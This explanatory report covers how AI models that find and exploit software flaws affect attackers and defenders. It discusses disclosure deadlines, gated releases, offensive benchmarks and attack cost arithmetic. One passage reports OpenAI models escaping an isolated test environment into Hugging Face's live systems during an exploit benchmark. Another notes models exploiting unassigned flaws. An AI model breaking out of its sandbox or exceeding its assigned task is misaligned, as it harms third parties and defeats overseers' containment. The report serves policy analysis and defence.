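# AI models that can attack software: how the speed of public release affects attackers and defenders

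## How software flaws are found, repaired and exploited

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can now find security flaws in software and write working attacks on them. The people who repair software use the same models to look for flaws. Releasing a new model to everyone therefore gives it to attackers and defenders at the same time. Since the spring of 2026, leading companies have sometimes held a model back, or offered it first to selected defenders, so that repairs could start before attacks did. Whether such a delay gives defenders useful time depends on how software gets repaired, a process that was slow long before AI was involved.

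A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the software should not allow, such as reading another person's files or taking over the machine. An exploit is working code or input that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits are separate jobs, and until recently both required skills that few people had. Experts searched code slowly and at great expense, and writing a sophisticated exploit could take them days or weeks more, according to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a briefing from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Flaws could go unnoticed for decades. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of an early-access programme for defenders, lists a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in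 a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

### The life of one flaw

In a hypothetical case, a vendor (the company or project that maintains a program) sells software that hospitals and law firms use to exchange documents over the internet. One part of the code does not check who is requesting a file, so a stranger can read other people's documents. The vendor did not find this flaw in its own tests.

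An outside researcher finds a flaw in a vendor's software and reports it privately through the vendor's bug bounty, a standing offer to pay for such reports. The day she reports it is day 0. She could have sold the flaw to someone else instead. IAPS points out that the maintainers of open-source software, whose code anyone may use and inspect, often offer little or no bounty, and that selling a serious flaw to brokers, criminals or governments pays more than reporting it.

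The vendor's engineers now have to confirm the fault, write a patch (a software change that removes the vulnerability) and test it. Testing is worth the time because a hospital cannot use a patch that stops documents from arriving. Project Zero (2019), Google's team of vulnerability researchers, describes several times when a vendor's first patch was incomplete or introduced a new vulnerability. In the invented case, the patch ships on day 47.

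A public notice goes out with the fix. It carries an identifier from the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list, a public catalogue of disclosed flaws, so that the vendor, the researcher and the hospital's technicians know they mean the same flaw. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, has run the list since 1999. It has grown from 321 entries that year to more than 300,000, according to Rijo (2026), in *CVE*. In September 2026 CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, published a plan to improve the quality of the entries as their number surges. The experts quoted by Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, were sceptical, partly because the plan left open how an entry should identify the software it concerns. This matters to a hospital trying to work out whether a notice applies to its own machines.

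A patch protects a system only once it is installed, which is the system owner's job. Willis (2025), also writing for Project Zero, pointed out that a flaw is fixed for the user only when the update is on the device. Some patches must first go through another company. For example, a chip maker may give its fix to a device maker, which has to build it into its own product before users can download it.

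One of the law firms installs the patch overnight. The hospital cannot take its system offline until a planned maintenance weekend on day 140. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, calls the interval between a fix's release and its installation the "patch gap". The hospital's patch gap is 93 days, which is long but not unusual. IAPS writes that many systems stay unpatched for months or years. It cites a small survey of organisations that run industrial equipment, in which a security company collected 150 responses and only 15 per cent of respondents applied patches monthly or more often.

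An attacker who finds the flaw before the patch is released on day 47 can exploit it while no fix exists, which makes it a zero-day. After that, attackers can locate the flaw by looking at what the vendor changed in the patch. The patch protects the law firm, but it also helps attackers target the hospital, which remains vulnerable until its maintenance weekend.

The term "zero-day" is used in different ways. Anthropic applies it to any flaw that the software's developers did not know about, whether or not anyone has used it in an attack. When Anthropic says that one model found thousands of zero-days, it is counting unknown flaws, not attacks.

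Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, sorts attackers into states, criminals, terrorists, hacktivists (who attack for a political or social cause), thrill seekers and insiders. States have large teams and some of the most advanced tools. Criminals mostly want money and can be well organised. Many thrill seekers have little skill and use whatever tools are publicly available. Lohn also distinguishes the target of an attack from those who defend it. The hospital is the target here, but the vendor does much of the defending, and a small organisation cannot afford a large security team or the best people.

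### Coordinated disclosure and its deadline

On day 0 the researcher took the first step of coordinated disclosure, which means telling the vendor about a flaw privately and publishing it only after a fix or a deadline. Much of the argument has been about the deadline. Google's researchers worked without one for over a decade and let vendors choose the date. Google's Project Zero team recalls that many fixes took more than six months and some never came. The team then began to give vendors 90 days, after which it would publish whether or not a patch existed. By July 2025 it had applied that deadline to 2,131 flaws, and vendors had patched all but 95 in time, some with a short extension. Ninety days became the industry norm, and economic models of disclosure also favour a medium-length deadline.

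One objection to publishing an unpatched flaw is that it helps attackers. Project Zero replied that its reports usually described only one of the several flaws an attacker needs. It argued that turning a report into a real attack took substantial further work, and that anyone capable of that work could have found a flaw of their own. This argument was reasonable when the work was difficult, but it weakens as tools make the work easier.

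*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) sets out three conditions under which coordinated disclosure protects users: attackers must not already know the flaw, the vendor must patch it before someone else can rediscover it, and turning the patch into an exploit must take long enough for system owners to update. For the hospital, this means that no attacker knew of the flaw on day 0, found it by day 47, or used the patch to build an exploit before day 140. The last condition was always doubtful, because the paper estimates that attackers used to need only days or weeks to turn a patch into an exploit, so a hospital that waited 93 days to update was already exposed.

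In November 2026 two organisations that report many flaws, Project Zero and Anthropic, concluded that the conditions behind the 90-day disclosure deadline no longer hold well enough to justify it. Silvanovich writes that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in software where it once found a few a year, and that AI has raised the risk of several parties finding the same flaw. She calls an exploit that immediately follows the patch "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior". Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) also reports more frequent rediscovery as models improve. Neither gives a figure for the rate of rediscovery, so the claim that it is rising is better supported than any estimate of how much.

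Both have shortened their windows. Under the rule that Project Zero had followed since 2021, set out in Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a vendor that patched within 90 days got a further 30 days before the details came out. The new rule counts only from the day of the report, whatever the vendor has done in the meantime. Anthropic's new windows, for flaws that it reports from January 2027, depend on how severe the flaw is. Applied to the invented flaw, with its patch on day 47, the rules give these dates:

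| Rule | Details may be published | Distance from the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | day 77 | 30 days after |
| Project Zero, since 13 November 2026 | day 90 | 43 days after |
| Project Zero, from 2 February 2027 | day 60 | 13 days after |
| Project Zero, from 3 January 2028 | day 30 | 17 days before |
| Anthropic, from 1 January 2027, high or critical severity | day 30 | 17 days before |
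| Anthropic, from 1 January 2027, other flaws | day 45 | 2 days before |

The rule now in force is more lenient than the old one for a vendor this quick, and is stricter only for patches that ship after day 60. Under the later steps, a vendor that needs 47 days to release a patch in 2028 will do so more than two weeks after the details of the flaw become public.

The two policies treat severity differently. Project Zero ignores it because severity affects how much harm a flaw can do, not whether attackers will find it. Anthropic allows more time for less serious flaws, which helps maintainers who cannot fix everything at once. The policies also differ on what should happen after a patch. Silvanovich thinks the old 30-day pause gave a false sense of secrecy, since attackers can read the patch anyway. Anthropic still waits before sharing full technical details, but has cut the wait from 45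 days to 30. If exploits follow patches almost immediately, Silvanovich has the stronger argument, because waiting then withholds information mainly from defenders.

Project Zero is tightening its rule in steps because vendors warned that an abrupt change would expose unfixed flaws to attackers. They also feared that engineers would rush to fix flaws with deadlines and delay work on worse ones. Some repairs cannot meet a short deadline. Anthropic says it will agree separate timetables for software that is hard to update, including critical infrastructure. Project Zero still allows rare exceptions, as it did for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown, which it kept private for 216 days. Both organisations set a seven-day deadline for flaws already under attack.

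### Why one skill serves both sides

The researcher and the attacker in the invented case do the same work until they find the flaw. Each reads the program for a place where it does something its developers did not intend. They differ in what they do with the finding, although security teams also write exploits to test their own defences. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) likewise observes that the knowledge and techniques behind attack and defence overlap. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the model it gave to defenders in April, describes the model's cyber capabilities as "inherently dual-use".

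Developers also report that the skill came largely from general improvement. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities to its strength in coding and reasoning, and the model led on coding tests at the time. This is the company's own explanation, but it is plausible because a model that understands a large program well enough to extend it is well placed to find its flaws. If so, developers would find it hard to leave the skill out of a model they want to sell to programmers. Deliberate training can still add to the skill. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a model trained specifically to find exploitable vulnerabilities and confirm that they are real.

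An equal gain in skill does not necessarily help both sides equally. The attacker has to find the flaw, build the exploit and strike, while the defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. Landolt and colleagues treat five tasks as ones a model can help with: finding flaws, writing exploits, working back from a patch to an exploit, writing patches and testing them. Installation is not on the list. In the invented case, the hospital's maintenance weekend stays on day 140 however good the vendor's model is.

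Patching is only one part of defence. Lohn collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours the attacker and nine that it favours the defender. The defender's advantages include controlling the layout of its own network and monitoring activity on it, neither of which depends on patching a flaw before an attacker exploits it. He concluded that the field is too varied to say in general which side AI will help.

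### Forms of release

An AI developer can decide who gets a new model and on what terms, though it cannot change when a hospital installs its patches. With API access, the model stays on the developer's servers and customers send it requests over the internet, so the developer can monitor what they do and cut them off. With an open-weight model, anyone can download and run the parameters, which are the numbers that determine the model's output, and nobody can recall them after release.

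In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps, as OpenAI did with its early language model GPT-2 in 2019. In a gated release, only users the developer has approved get access. Mythos Preview was released this way through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* describes a comparable scheme for verified individuals and teams. A safeguarded public release is open to everyone, but filters refuse dangerous requests or redirect them, for instance to a less capable model.

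Developers combine these forms. Under the arrangement in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber*, ordinary customers get the model with standard safeguards and approved defenders get it with fewer restrictions. Developers do this partly because filters can't easily distinguish defenders from attackers. A maintainer checking her own code and an attacker studying the same code may send requests that look identical, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* acknowledges that building safeguards that are both strong enough and precise enough is a major challenge. A gate avoids this problem because the developer judges the user instead of the request. It gives approved defenders a head start, a period when they can use a capability that attackers don't yet have. The head start ends when attackers get the same model or a substitute, which is another model with roughly the capability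 that the gate withholds.

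## What AI models can do in tests of offensive skill

A head start is useful only if the withheld model can do things that attackers' existing tools cannot. Most of the public evidence on this comes from tests in which researchers have a model attack a target they control and record how far it gets. Governments, universities and the models' developers run these tests, usually with the filters for ordinary customers switched off to find out the most a model can do.

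### Hacking exercises

In a capture-the-flag exercise, the tester hides a piece of text, the flag, inside a system, and the model has to exploit a weakness to reach it. Most exercises cover a single skill, such as attacking a website or breaking a cipher. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses these exercises to estimate how much a model could help a human attacker, and longer tests that cover a whole attack to estimate what a model could do alone.

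Scores on these exercises have risen quickly. OpenAI reported 27 per cent for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 76 per cent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its exercises by difficulty, and before April 2025 no model could complete an expert-level one. Mythos Preview succeeded at that level 73 per cent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

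### A simulated company network

A real attacker has to string many steps together across several machines, often over days or weeks. To test whether a model can do this, AISI built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. The model starts inside the network, so it does not have to break in, and must steal data from a protected internal database. This takes 32 steps, from surveying the network to taking it over. The steps are grouped into nine milestones, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). Each attempt has a budget of up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

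*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises the early results, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in March 2026. Over 18 months, the best public models went from making almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack. The best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as its counterpart 18 months before. A full attempt cost about £65, though no public model finished the attack. The models did worst at reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) and at managing several processes at once.

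In AISI's tests in April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. Because there were only ten attempts, Mythos Preview's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent, so the rise in average steps is firmer evidence than the three completions.

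Later results support the same conclusion. AISI tested a later version of Mythos Preview, which finished 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint assessment in which the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the strongest of them finished six or seven times in ten, and an open-weight model finished once.

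AISI also runs Cooling Tower, a network that imitates an industrial site. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the network's ordinary office systems before reaching the industrial equipment, but the newer checkpoint finished in 3 of 10 attempts. A developer can therefore make a model considerably better at attacks without releasing it under a new name. AISI also found that Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the 100-million-token limit, and expects that it would get further with a higher limit.

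### ExploitGym

Two benchmarks published in May 2026 test only whether a model can write a working exploit for a flaw that the tester specifies. They have similar names but different targets, rules and scores.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) collects 898 real flaws from ordinary programs, the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) and V8 (the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome). The model receives a description of a flaw and an input that triggers it, and has two hours to turn them into an exploit. It must run code that it isn't authorized to run, and prove this by retrieving secret data. A separate AI judge checks that the exploit used the specified flaw. University researchers designed the benchmark, though staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are co-authors and Anthropic helped run the tests of Mythos Preview.

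With standard defences switched off, Mythos Preview exploited 157 flaws, GPT-5.5 exploited 120 and GPT-5.4 exploited 54. No other model exploited more than 15. Claude Opus 4.7 exploited 7, fewer than the older Opus 4.6's 15, because it often classified a flaw as unexploitable early on and stopped. The ranking depended on the target. On the Linux kernel, GPT-5.5 exploited 22 flaws and Mythos Preview exploited 12.

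The researchers then repeated the successful tasks with the usual defences on. Mythos Preview still succeeded on 45 of its 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 21 of its 120. When the researchers switched OpenAI's default filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress on any exploit.

The headline count leaves out some of what the models did. Mythos Preview retrieved the hidden secret in 226 tasks, but in 69 of them it used a different flaw from the one assigned. Usually the model had found an easier flaw nearby. In rarer cases a model rejected the assigned flaw as useless and searched for a new one, which is closer to what a real attacker does.

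Later scores come from OpenAI. Its *GPT-6 Astra* compares the company's models with Anthropic's, and The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures for its "Cyber" models, which are versions for approved security professionals.

| Reported by | Model | ExploitGym score |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 17.5% |
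| Wang and colleagues, May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 13.4% |
| Wang and colleagues, May 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 6.0% |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1, with fewer safeguards | 30.4% |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Claude Fable 5, with fewer safeguards | 28.4% |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% |
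| OpenAI, via The Hacker News, November 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber | 48.5% |
| OpenAI, via The Hacker News, November 2026 | GPT-5.6 Cyber | 32.1% |

Scores from different announcements are hard to compare. OpenAI lifted the time limit for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, though it says this made little difference. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* gives GPT-5.5-Cyber 39.5 per cent, but OpenAI later reported only 32.1 per cent for its successor. Yet when the successor came out in August, The Hacker News (2026) reported that it had beaten GPT-5.5-Cyber on this benchmark, so the test conditions must have changed. Comparisons within one announcement are more reliable, and the November figures show a rise from 32.1 to 48.5 per cent between two models launched about three months apart.

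### ExploitBench

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses only 41 flaws, all in the V8 JavaScript engine, and keeps the engine's defences on. It also gives the model the patch for each flaw, so the model is in the position of an attacker during the patch gap. Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each of these flaws, which suggests how hard they are to exploit.

The benchmark records how far a model gets through 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the model's choosing. The eight public models in the study nearly always reached the faulty code, and several could often crash the program, but none ran code of its choosing in the main test. GPT-5.5 did so once, when it worked through OpenAI's own coding tool. Mythos Preview did so on 18 of the 41 flaws. Its runs cost an average of $204, against $51 for GPT-5.5 and $30 for Claude Opus 4.7, so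 the £65 price from early 2026 may be too low for an attempt with a model of this class.

CAISI has also run ExploitBench, and reports the share of attack goals that each model achieves. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) lists CAISI's scores as 57.2 per cent for Mythos Preview, 40.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 38.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8. By September, OpenAI was reporting 100 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, 78.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70 per cent for Claude Opus 5.

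OpenAI doubted the perfect score because the flaws were public and Astra might have learned about them in training, so it built a new version of the test using 20 serious V8 flaws from June to August 2026. Astra scored 39 per cent on it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5 per cent, or 11.5 per cent when OpenAI relaxed the limits on its runs. Memorisation may not explain Astra's whole drop from 100 to 39 per cent, because the new version includes attacks on complete releases of Chrome and some of its flaws may not be exploitable. Even so, 39 per cent is the better guide to what Astra can do with a newly disclosed browser flaw. Astra also found and used two previously unreported flaws during the test.

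### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI uses results like these to rate models under its Preparedness Framework, a December 2023 policy that ties a model's safeguards to its capabilities. A model reaches the highest level in cybersecurity, "Critical", if it can find unknown flaws and write working exploits of every severity for many hardened (specially protected) critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

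OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol at "High", the level below "Critical", because the model could find flaws and produce parts of exploits but could not complete an attack on a hardened target by itself. On 7 August 2026, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could no longer rule out a Critical rating for Astra, which was still in development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September, the first time the company had given it to any model. Astra's release began two days later, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The rating describes what the model can do with the right tools and access, but the public version refuses to write exploits. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber the same rating in November.

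As well as the benchmarks, Astra took tests led by human experts, in which it found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and built working attacks on both. That is strong evidence of skill, but the first condition requires success against many hardened systems, and OpenAI has described only two.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reaches a more cautious conclusion. Irregular, a security-testing company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, gave Astra 226 challenges on real, current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither solved any in the hardest group, and Irregular concluded that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The two companies may be using "hardened" differently, since a browser with its normal protections is hardened by most standards, but some systems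 are better defended.

Developers also have a commercial interest in how dangerous their models sound. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that such announcements can also serve as publicity when companies are competing for investment. In this case the rating also had a drawback for OpenAI, which delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. Irregular is a partner of OpenAI, but its figures support the claim that Astra was a large improvement on the previous model.

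### What the tests leave out

AISI's simulated networks have no security staff watching for intruders and little of the software such staff would use. A model also isn't penalized for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone has given it access. Whether it could attack a well-defended one remains unknown.

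The limited evidence suggests that models are improving more slowly at avoiding detection. The National Cyber Security Centre observed in March that the models' attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. In Irregular's short exercises on evading detection, Astra scored 52 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 51 per cent, although Astra was well ahead on most other measures. There were few exercises, so a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed.

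In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment that the company believed was isolated and got into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were running ExploitGym with reduced safeguards, and they used a previously unknown flaw along the way. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the poor isolation and the decision to reduce the safeguards more than any intent on the models' part. The incident still showed that the models could get into a real company's systems, which tests on simulated networks can't show.

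Test rules can also cause models' skill to be underestimated. Wang and colleagues gave each model one attempt per flaw. Mythos Preview exploited 157 flaws, while all the runs combined, including some with a six-hour limit, exploited 239. An attacker could likewise exploit more flaws by using several models and allowing more time.

In all these tests the researchers choose the target, and in the two exploit benchmarks they also choose the flaw. A criminal has to find a victim who is both vulnerable and able to pay, and then turn access into money without getting caught. None of the scores measures how much a model helps with these tasks.

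## How cheaper attempts change the attacker's calculation

A criminal who attacks for money needs the expected takings from an attempt to exceed its cost. This means p × v must be greater than c, where p is the chance of success, v is what the attacker would collect from the target and c is the cost of the attempt. A target is therefore worth attacking only if v is greater than c/p. A new model can lower this threshold by making attempts cheaper or more likely to succeed.

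In an invented example, a skilled attacker puts $10,000 worth of work into each attempt and succeeds one time in five. The smallest target worth attacking is $10,000/0.2, or $50,000. An automated attempt costs $100 and succeeds one time in fifty, so its threshold is $100/0.02, or $5,000. The automated method succeeds a tenth as often but costs a hundredth as much, so it is worth using against targets a tenth as valuable.

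A budget of $100,000 buys 10 skilled attempts, of which about 2 should succeed, or 1,000 automated ones, of which about 20 should. Each success therefore costs about $50,000 with skilled attempts and $5,000 with automated ones. Against targets worth $20,000 each, the skilled attempts bring in $40,000, a loss of $60,000, while the automated ones bring in $400,000, a profit of $300,000. The less reliable attacker can threaten more victims because many more organisations can pay $5,000 than can pay $50,000.

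If the attacker gets only one try at each target, skilled manual work is still more profitable for targets worth more than $55,000. If the attacker can keep trying, eleven automated attempts cost $1,100 and have about the same 20 per cent chance of success as one skilled attempt. This assumes that the attempts are independent, which is often false. All eleven will fail if the target has no flaw that the model can find, and early failures may alert the target's security staff.

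In this calculation, v is the attacker's gain, not the victim's loss. A hospital that has to cancel operations may lose far more than any ransom it pays, so an attack that earns a criminal very little can still do great harm. The calculation fits government spies less well, because they want information and may spend more on getting it than anyone would pay for it.

A better model can raise p sharply. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 try several hundred times to turn flaws it had found in an older version of Firefox into working exploits, and it succeeded twice. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. If the number of attempts was similar, p rose about ninetyfold. Mythos Preview costs more to run. On ExploitBench, it cost roughly seven times as much per attempt as Claude Opus 4.7. Even with a sevenfold increase in price per attempt, the cost of a working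 exploit would have fallen by more than 90 per cent. The cost of a complete attack would have fallen by less, because an exploit is only one part of it.

### Scarce labour as protection

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that a shortage of skilled people has limited attackers for more than a decade. Sophisticated attacks took expert work, and the one on Equifax, an American credit bureau, took months. Attackers therefore either concentrated on a few valuable targets or ran simple automated tools against thousands. Several layers of protection were often enough for an ordinary company, because no attacker had enough skilled people to work through every layer at every company. An AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps, can adapt to each system somewhat as a person would, and an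 attacker can run many at once.

Labour costs also protected software with few users. Studying a program, then building and testing an exploit, costs about the same whether the program has twenty users or a million. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that this work costs $50,000. If 10,000 organisations run the program, the exploit costs $5 per target. If only 20 do, it costs $2,500 per target, and at a success rate of 0.02, a successful attack must yield $125,000 to cover that cost alone. If a model does the same work for $1,000, the cost per target falls to $50 and the required yield to $2,500. Zhuo and colleagues therefore expect attackers to target niche web services and barely maintained components, and to move from there into more valuable systems.

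AI agents could also increase the money an attacker makes from each break-in. Criminals have relied on generic schemes such as ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, because tailoring the demand to each victim took too much work. Agents that can read a victim's documents, images and recordings could work out what that victim would pay most to protect.

Zhuo and colleagues also consider the view that criminals will make little use of agents because attacks need stealth and discipline, and criminals may not trust a costly tool that often fails. They reply that early phishing kits, ready-made packages for running email scams, were also unreliable but still made money, and that automating even part of an attack changes its cost. This is a good reason to expect criminals to adopt agents, but a weaker reason to expect them to attack very small targets. The reason is weaker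 there because Zhuo and colleagues assume that the attacker is limited mainly by human labour and that failed attempts hardly matter, whereas in practice failures can be expensive.

### The costs that stay

One attempt on AISI's simulated network cost £65, which covered only the model. A criminal also needs servers and accounts that investigators cannot easily trace, and may lose them when a defender notices the attack. Some attempts lead to an arrest. After a successful break-in, someone has to negotiate with the victim or find a buyer for the data, and then move the money without a bank or the police stopping it.

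Some of these costs, r, come with every attempt, so they add to c. The attacker pays the cost of turning access into money, m, only after a success, so it reduces what the attacker keeps. The minimum value of a target worth attacking becomes (c + r)/p + m.

Suppose that each attempt carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a loss that the attacker would value at $200,000, whether in seized equipment or time in prison. That adds $200 to every attempt. Suppose also that turning one break-in into money costs $3,000. All the figures below are invented:

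| | Skilled manual attempt | Automated attempt | Automated attempt with a nearly free model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the attempt (c) | $10,000 | $100 | $1 |
| Chance of success (p) | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Smallest target, counting c alone | $50,000 | $5,000 | $50 |
| Smallest target, adding the risk of detection and arrest | $51,000 | $15,000 | $10,050 |
| Smallest target, adding the cost of turning access into money | $54,000 | $18,000 | $13,050 |

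The risk of getting caught barely changes the skilled attacker's threshold but triples the automated attacker's, because an attacker who succeeds one time in fifty runs that risk fifty times for each success. The risk also puts a floor under the threshold, so cutting the price of an automated attempt from $100 to $1 lowers the threshold only from $18,000 to $13,050. At $1 per attempt, the attacker would gain more from quieter or more reliable attempts than from a cheaper model.

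Failures therefore matter to any attacker whom defenders can block or the police can reach, but they matter less to a group in a country whose police leave it alone. Models may also reduce the risks of failure. Zhuo and colleagues expect agents to vary their methods and behave like ordinary users of a system, which would make them harder to detect. In this year's tests, though, models improved less at avoiding detection than at most other skills. As long as people do the negotiating and move the money, a gang with enough staff to handle ten victims a month gains little from breaking into a hundred.

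### OpenAI's Linux kernel project

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November 2026, provides the largest public example of what exploits now cost. OpenAI built a system of agents that searched the Linux kernel for flaws, checked that they were real, assessed whether an attacker could exploit them and drafted patches. The project concentrated on local privilege escalation, in which someone with an ordinary account on a machine gains full control of it (root access).

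EconoTimes' *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Cyber Developed 948 Linux Exploits* reports that OpenAI reproduced 1,724 flaws and developed 948 working exploits. *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026), on the Russian open-source news site OpenNET, adds that the agents had narrowed the search to 2.8 million lines, or 7 per cent of the kernel's code. They also produced exploits for another 291 flaws that leak information. In February, Zhuo and colleagues wrote that agents "may not routinely discover new zero-day vulnerabilities". That caution is now out of date, even though a third of the Linux flaws were being publicly discussed, according to Fadilpašić's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (2026).

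OpenAI says the run had "an API cost of $1.2 million", which is the charge for using the model. OpenAI gives this figure for a run that also produced patches, while OpenNET describes it as the cost of analysing the code and generating the exploits. Either way, it excludes the salaries of the engineers who built the system and the time of the people who, according to OpenNET, checked every exploit and patch. An attacker could skip the patches and much of the checking, but would still have to build a similar system.

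Subject to those limits, OpenNET's slightly more precise total of $1.21 million comes to about $700 per reproduced flaw, or $1,280 per working exploit. Kovacs (2026) gives the same price per exploit in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* and describes the model as unreleased, so attackers could not have bought this result at the time.

OpenNET compares the $1,280 price with the $20,000 to $70,000 that the hacking contests Pwn2Own and TyphoonPWN pay for one such exploit, which is 16 to 55 times as much. The real saving is probably smaller, because a prize has to cover a researcher's time and the API cost excludes labour. The $1,280 is also an average over a very large run. Someone who wanted a single exploit would have to pay the full cost of the early work of deciding where to look, instead of spreading it over 947 others.

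The price also depends heavily on how well the system is defended. OpenAI's exploits worked on typical versions of Linux with the usual protections switched on, but only 21 of the root exploits worked in the more restricted setting of kernelCTF, a contest that Google runs for attacks on the kernel. Dividing the cost of the whole run by those 21 gives about $58,000 each, well within the range of the contest prizes. This estimate is probably too high, since an attacker who aimed at hardened systems from the start could concentrate on them. Still, it suggests that restricting what a system exposes can make an attack many times more expensive without fixing a single flaw. Even so, 21 is a large number by human standards. According to OpenNET, contestants had demonstrated 26 such exploits at kernelCTF in all of 2026.

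These exploits work only once the attacker is already on the machine, so none of them is a complete attack. Linux is also a poor test of the labour-scarcity argument, because so many servers run it that even a $70,000 exploit costs little per potential victim. Making that exploit cheaper hardly changes the attacker's calculation. The same saving would matter much more for a program with twenty users, provided that a model can search it as cheaply as it searches Linux.

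### The defender's sum

Defenders can search for flaws just as cheaply, and one repair can protect every user of a program. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a flaw gives each of 10,000 organisations a 1 per cent chance of losing $50,000. The total expected loss is $5 million. If it costs $20,000 to find the flaw and to write and test a repair, and everyone installs it, the repair prevents expected losses of 250 times its cost.

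If only 60 per cent of organisations have installed the update when the attacks begin, $2 million of the expected loss remains, however little the vendor spent on the repair. Each organisation also has to compare its own expected loss, $500 on average, with the cost of updating. An office that can update overnight for $50 should do so at once. For the hospital in the earlier example, taking a system offline may cost $3,000, so waiting for the maintenance weekend looks sensible. A cheaper model reduces the vendor's $20,000 cost but not the hospital's $3,000. But if cheaper attacks raise the hospital's chance of being attacked from 1 to 10 per cent, its expected loss rises to $5,000 and an emergency update becomes the better choice.

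A maintainer has to review a repair before anyone can install it. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), which announced the wider programme behind the Linux work, acknowledged that "discovery alone does not protect users" and that many maintainers already had more reports to sort through with the same time and resources. The programme, which OpenAI runs with the security company Trail of Bits, therefore has engineers review findings first. By early November, OpenAI had sent the kernel's maintainers 304 critical findings with candidate patches, according to EconoTimes.

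OpenAI says the maintainers are moving quickly to patch the flaws, but Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* reports that they describe themselves as "completely overwhelmed". Both could be true if maintainers deal promptly with well-documented reports that come with a patch and fall behind on the rest. Attackers and maintainers also have different sources of money. A criminal can recover the cost of a search from the victims, whereas maintainers of free software usually can't charge their users and depend on sponsors such as OpenAI.

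Over time, repair has an advantage over attack, because no attacker can use a flaw that everyone has patched. If the number of findable flaws stayed fixed, defenders could eventually fix them all. But OpenAI also found that stronger models find more vulnerabilities, so a new model can find flaws in code that defenders had already searched with an older one.

### What a public release changes

When a developer releases a stronger model to everyone, skilled groups can work more cheaply, people who could not attack before may become able to, and attackers of every kind can make more attempts. These effects work differently but can occur together.

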